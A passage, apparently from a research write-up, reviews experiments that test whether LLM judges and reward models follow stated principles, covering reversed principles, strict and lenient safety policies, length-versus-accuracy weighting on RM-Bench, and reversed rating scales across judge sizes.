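Reversing every principle in PrincipleBench would make it a much harder test for judges that ignore the principle. A judge told to choose the response that repeats itself, or the one with factual errors, would almost always face a conflict pair. The plain reward model would score 10.5% instead of 89.5%, and only a judge that followed the principle could do well. Testing one family of models at several sizes on the same pairs with the reversed principles would directly show the size at which judges start to apply the principle.

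The closest published experiments provide only partial evidence about the effect of judge size. Bagaria and colleagues reversed medical criteria, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* had judges apply a strict policy and then a lenient one. Judges generally changed their verdicts more often in the policy test, but the two tests differ too much to attribute the gap to judge size.

As a control, the researchers in the second study moved the exceptions to a different place in the policy without changing what it allowed, and the judges still changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts. A reversal experiment needs this baseline because a judge that answers partly at random will reverse some verdicts whatever the clause requires. At least 32% of verdicts changed with the strictness of the policy, so most of that change must have been a response to the policy's content.

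Yu and colleagues ran a related test on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong response is the longer or more polished one. They wrote five principles that weighted length and accuracy differently, from rewarding only length to rewarding only accuracy. RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter judge, chose the correct response 82.5% of the time when told to consider only accuracy, and 81.6% when told to use length to break ties. It chose the correct response notably less often when the two had equal weight, as the principle requires, since a long, wrong response and a short, correct one each meet half of it. The judge was therefore responding to the stated priorities and not only to its own preference.

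The wording of a principle also mattered. Telling the judge that good responses should be "accurate and detailed" sometimes led to worse verdicts than a vague instruction to prefer good responses. The best results came from a principle that also explained what to do when accuracy and detail conflict. If a constitution lists virtues without ranking them, even a capable judge may fall back on its generic preference.

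The most direct comparison of judge sizes comes from a test that reversed a rating scale instead of a principle. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) had judges grade responses with rubrics numbered in the usual direction, then with the numbers reversed so that, for example, 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. The study converted the reversed scores back and measured how often they matched the originals. A judge that relied on the descriptions would give the same grade both times, apart from random variation. To measure that variation, the study ran each judge twice on the original scale. The two runs agreed between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the judge, so some judges were very inconsistent even when the scale stayed the same.

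Agreement after the reversal did not exceed agreement between identical runs in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the shortfall measures how much the numbers themselves influenced the judge. Larger judges were not less affected. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters had a larger shortfall than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks. Treating high numbers as good is probably very common in the text that models learn from, and a larger model may have learned the habit more thoroughly. Pairwise judging avoids this problem because the judge chooses between responses instead of scoring them.
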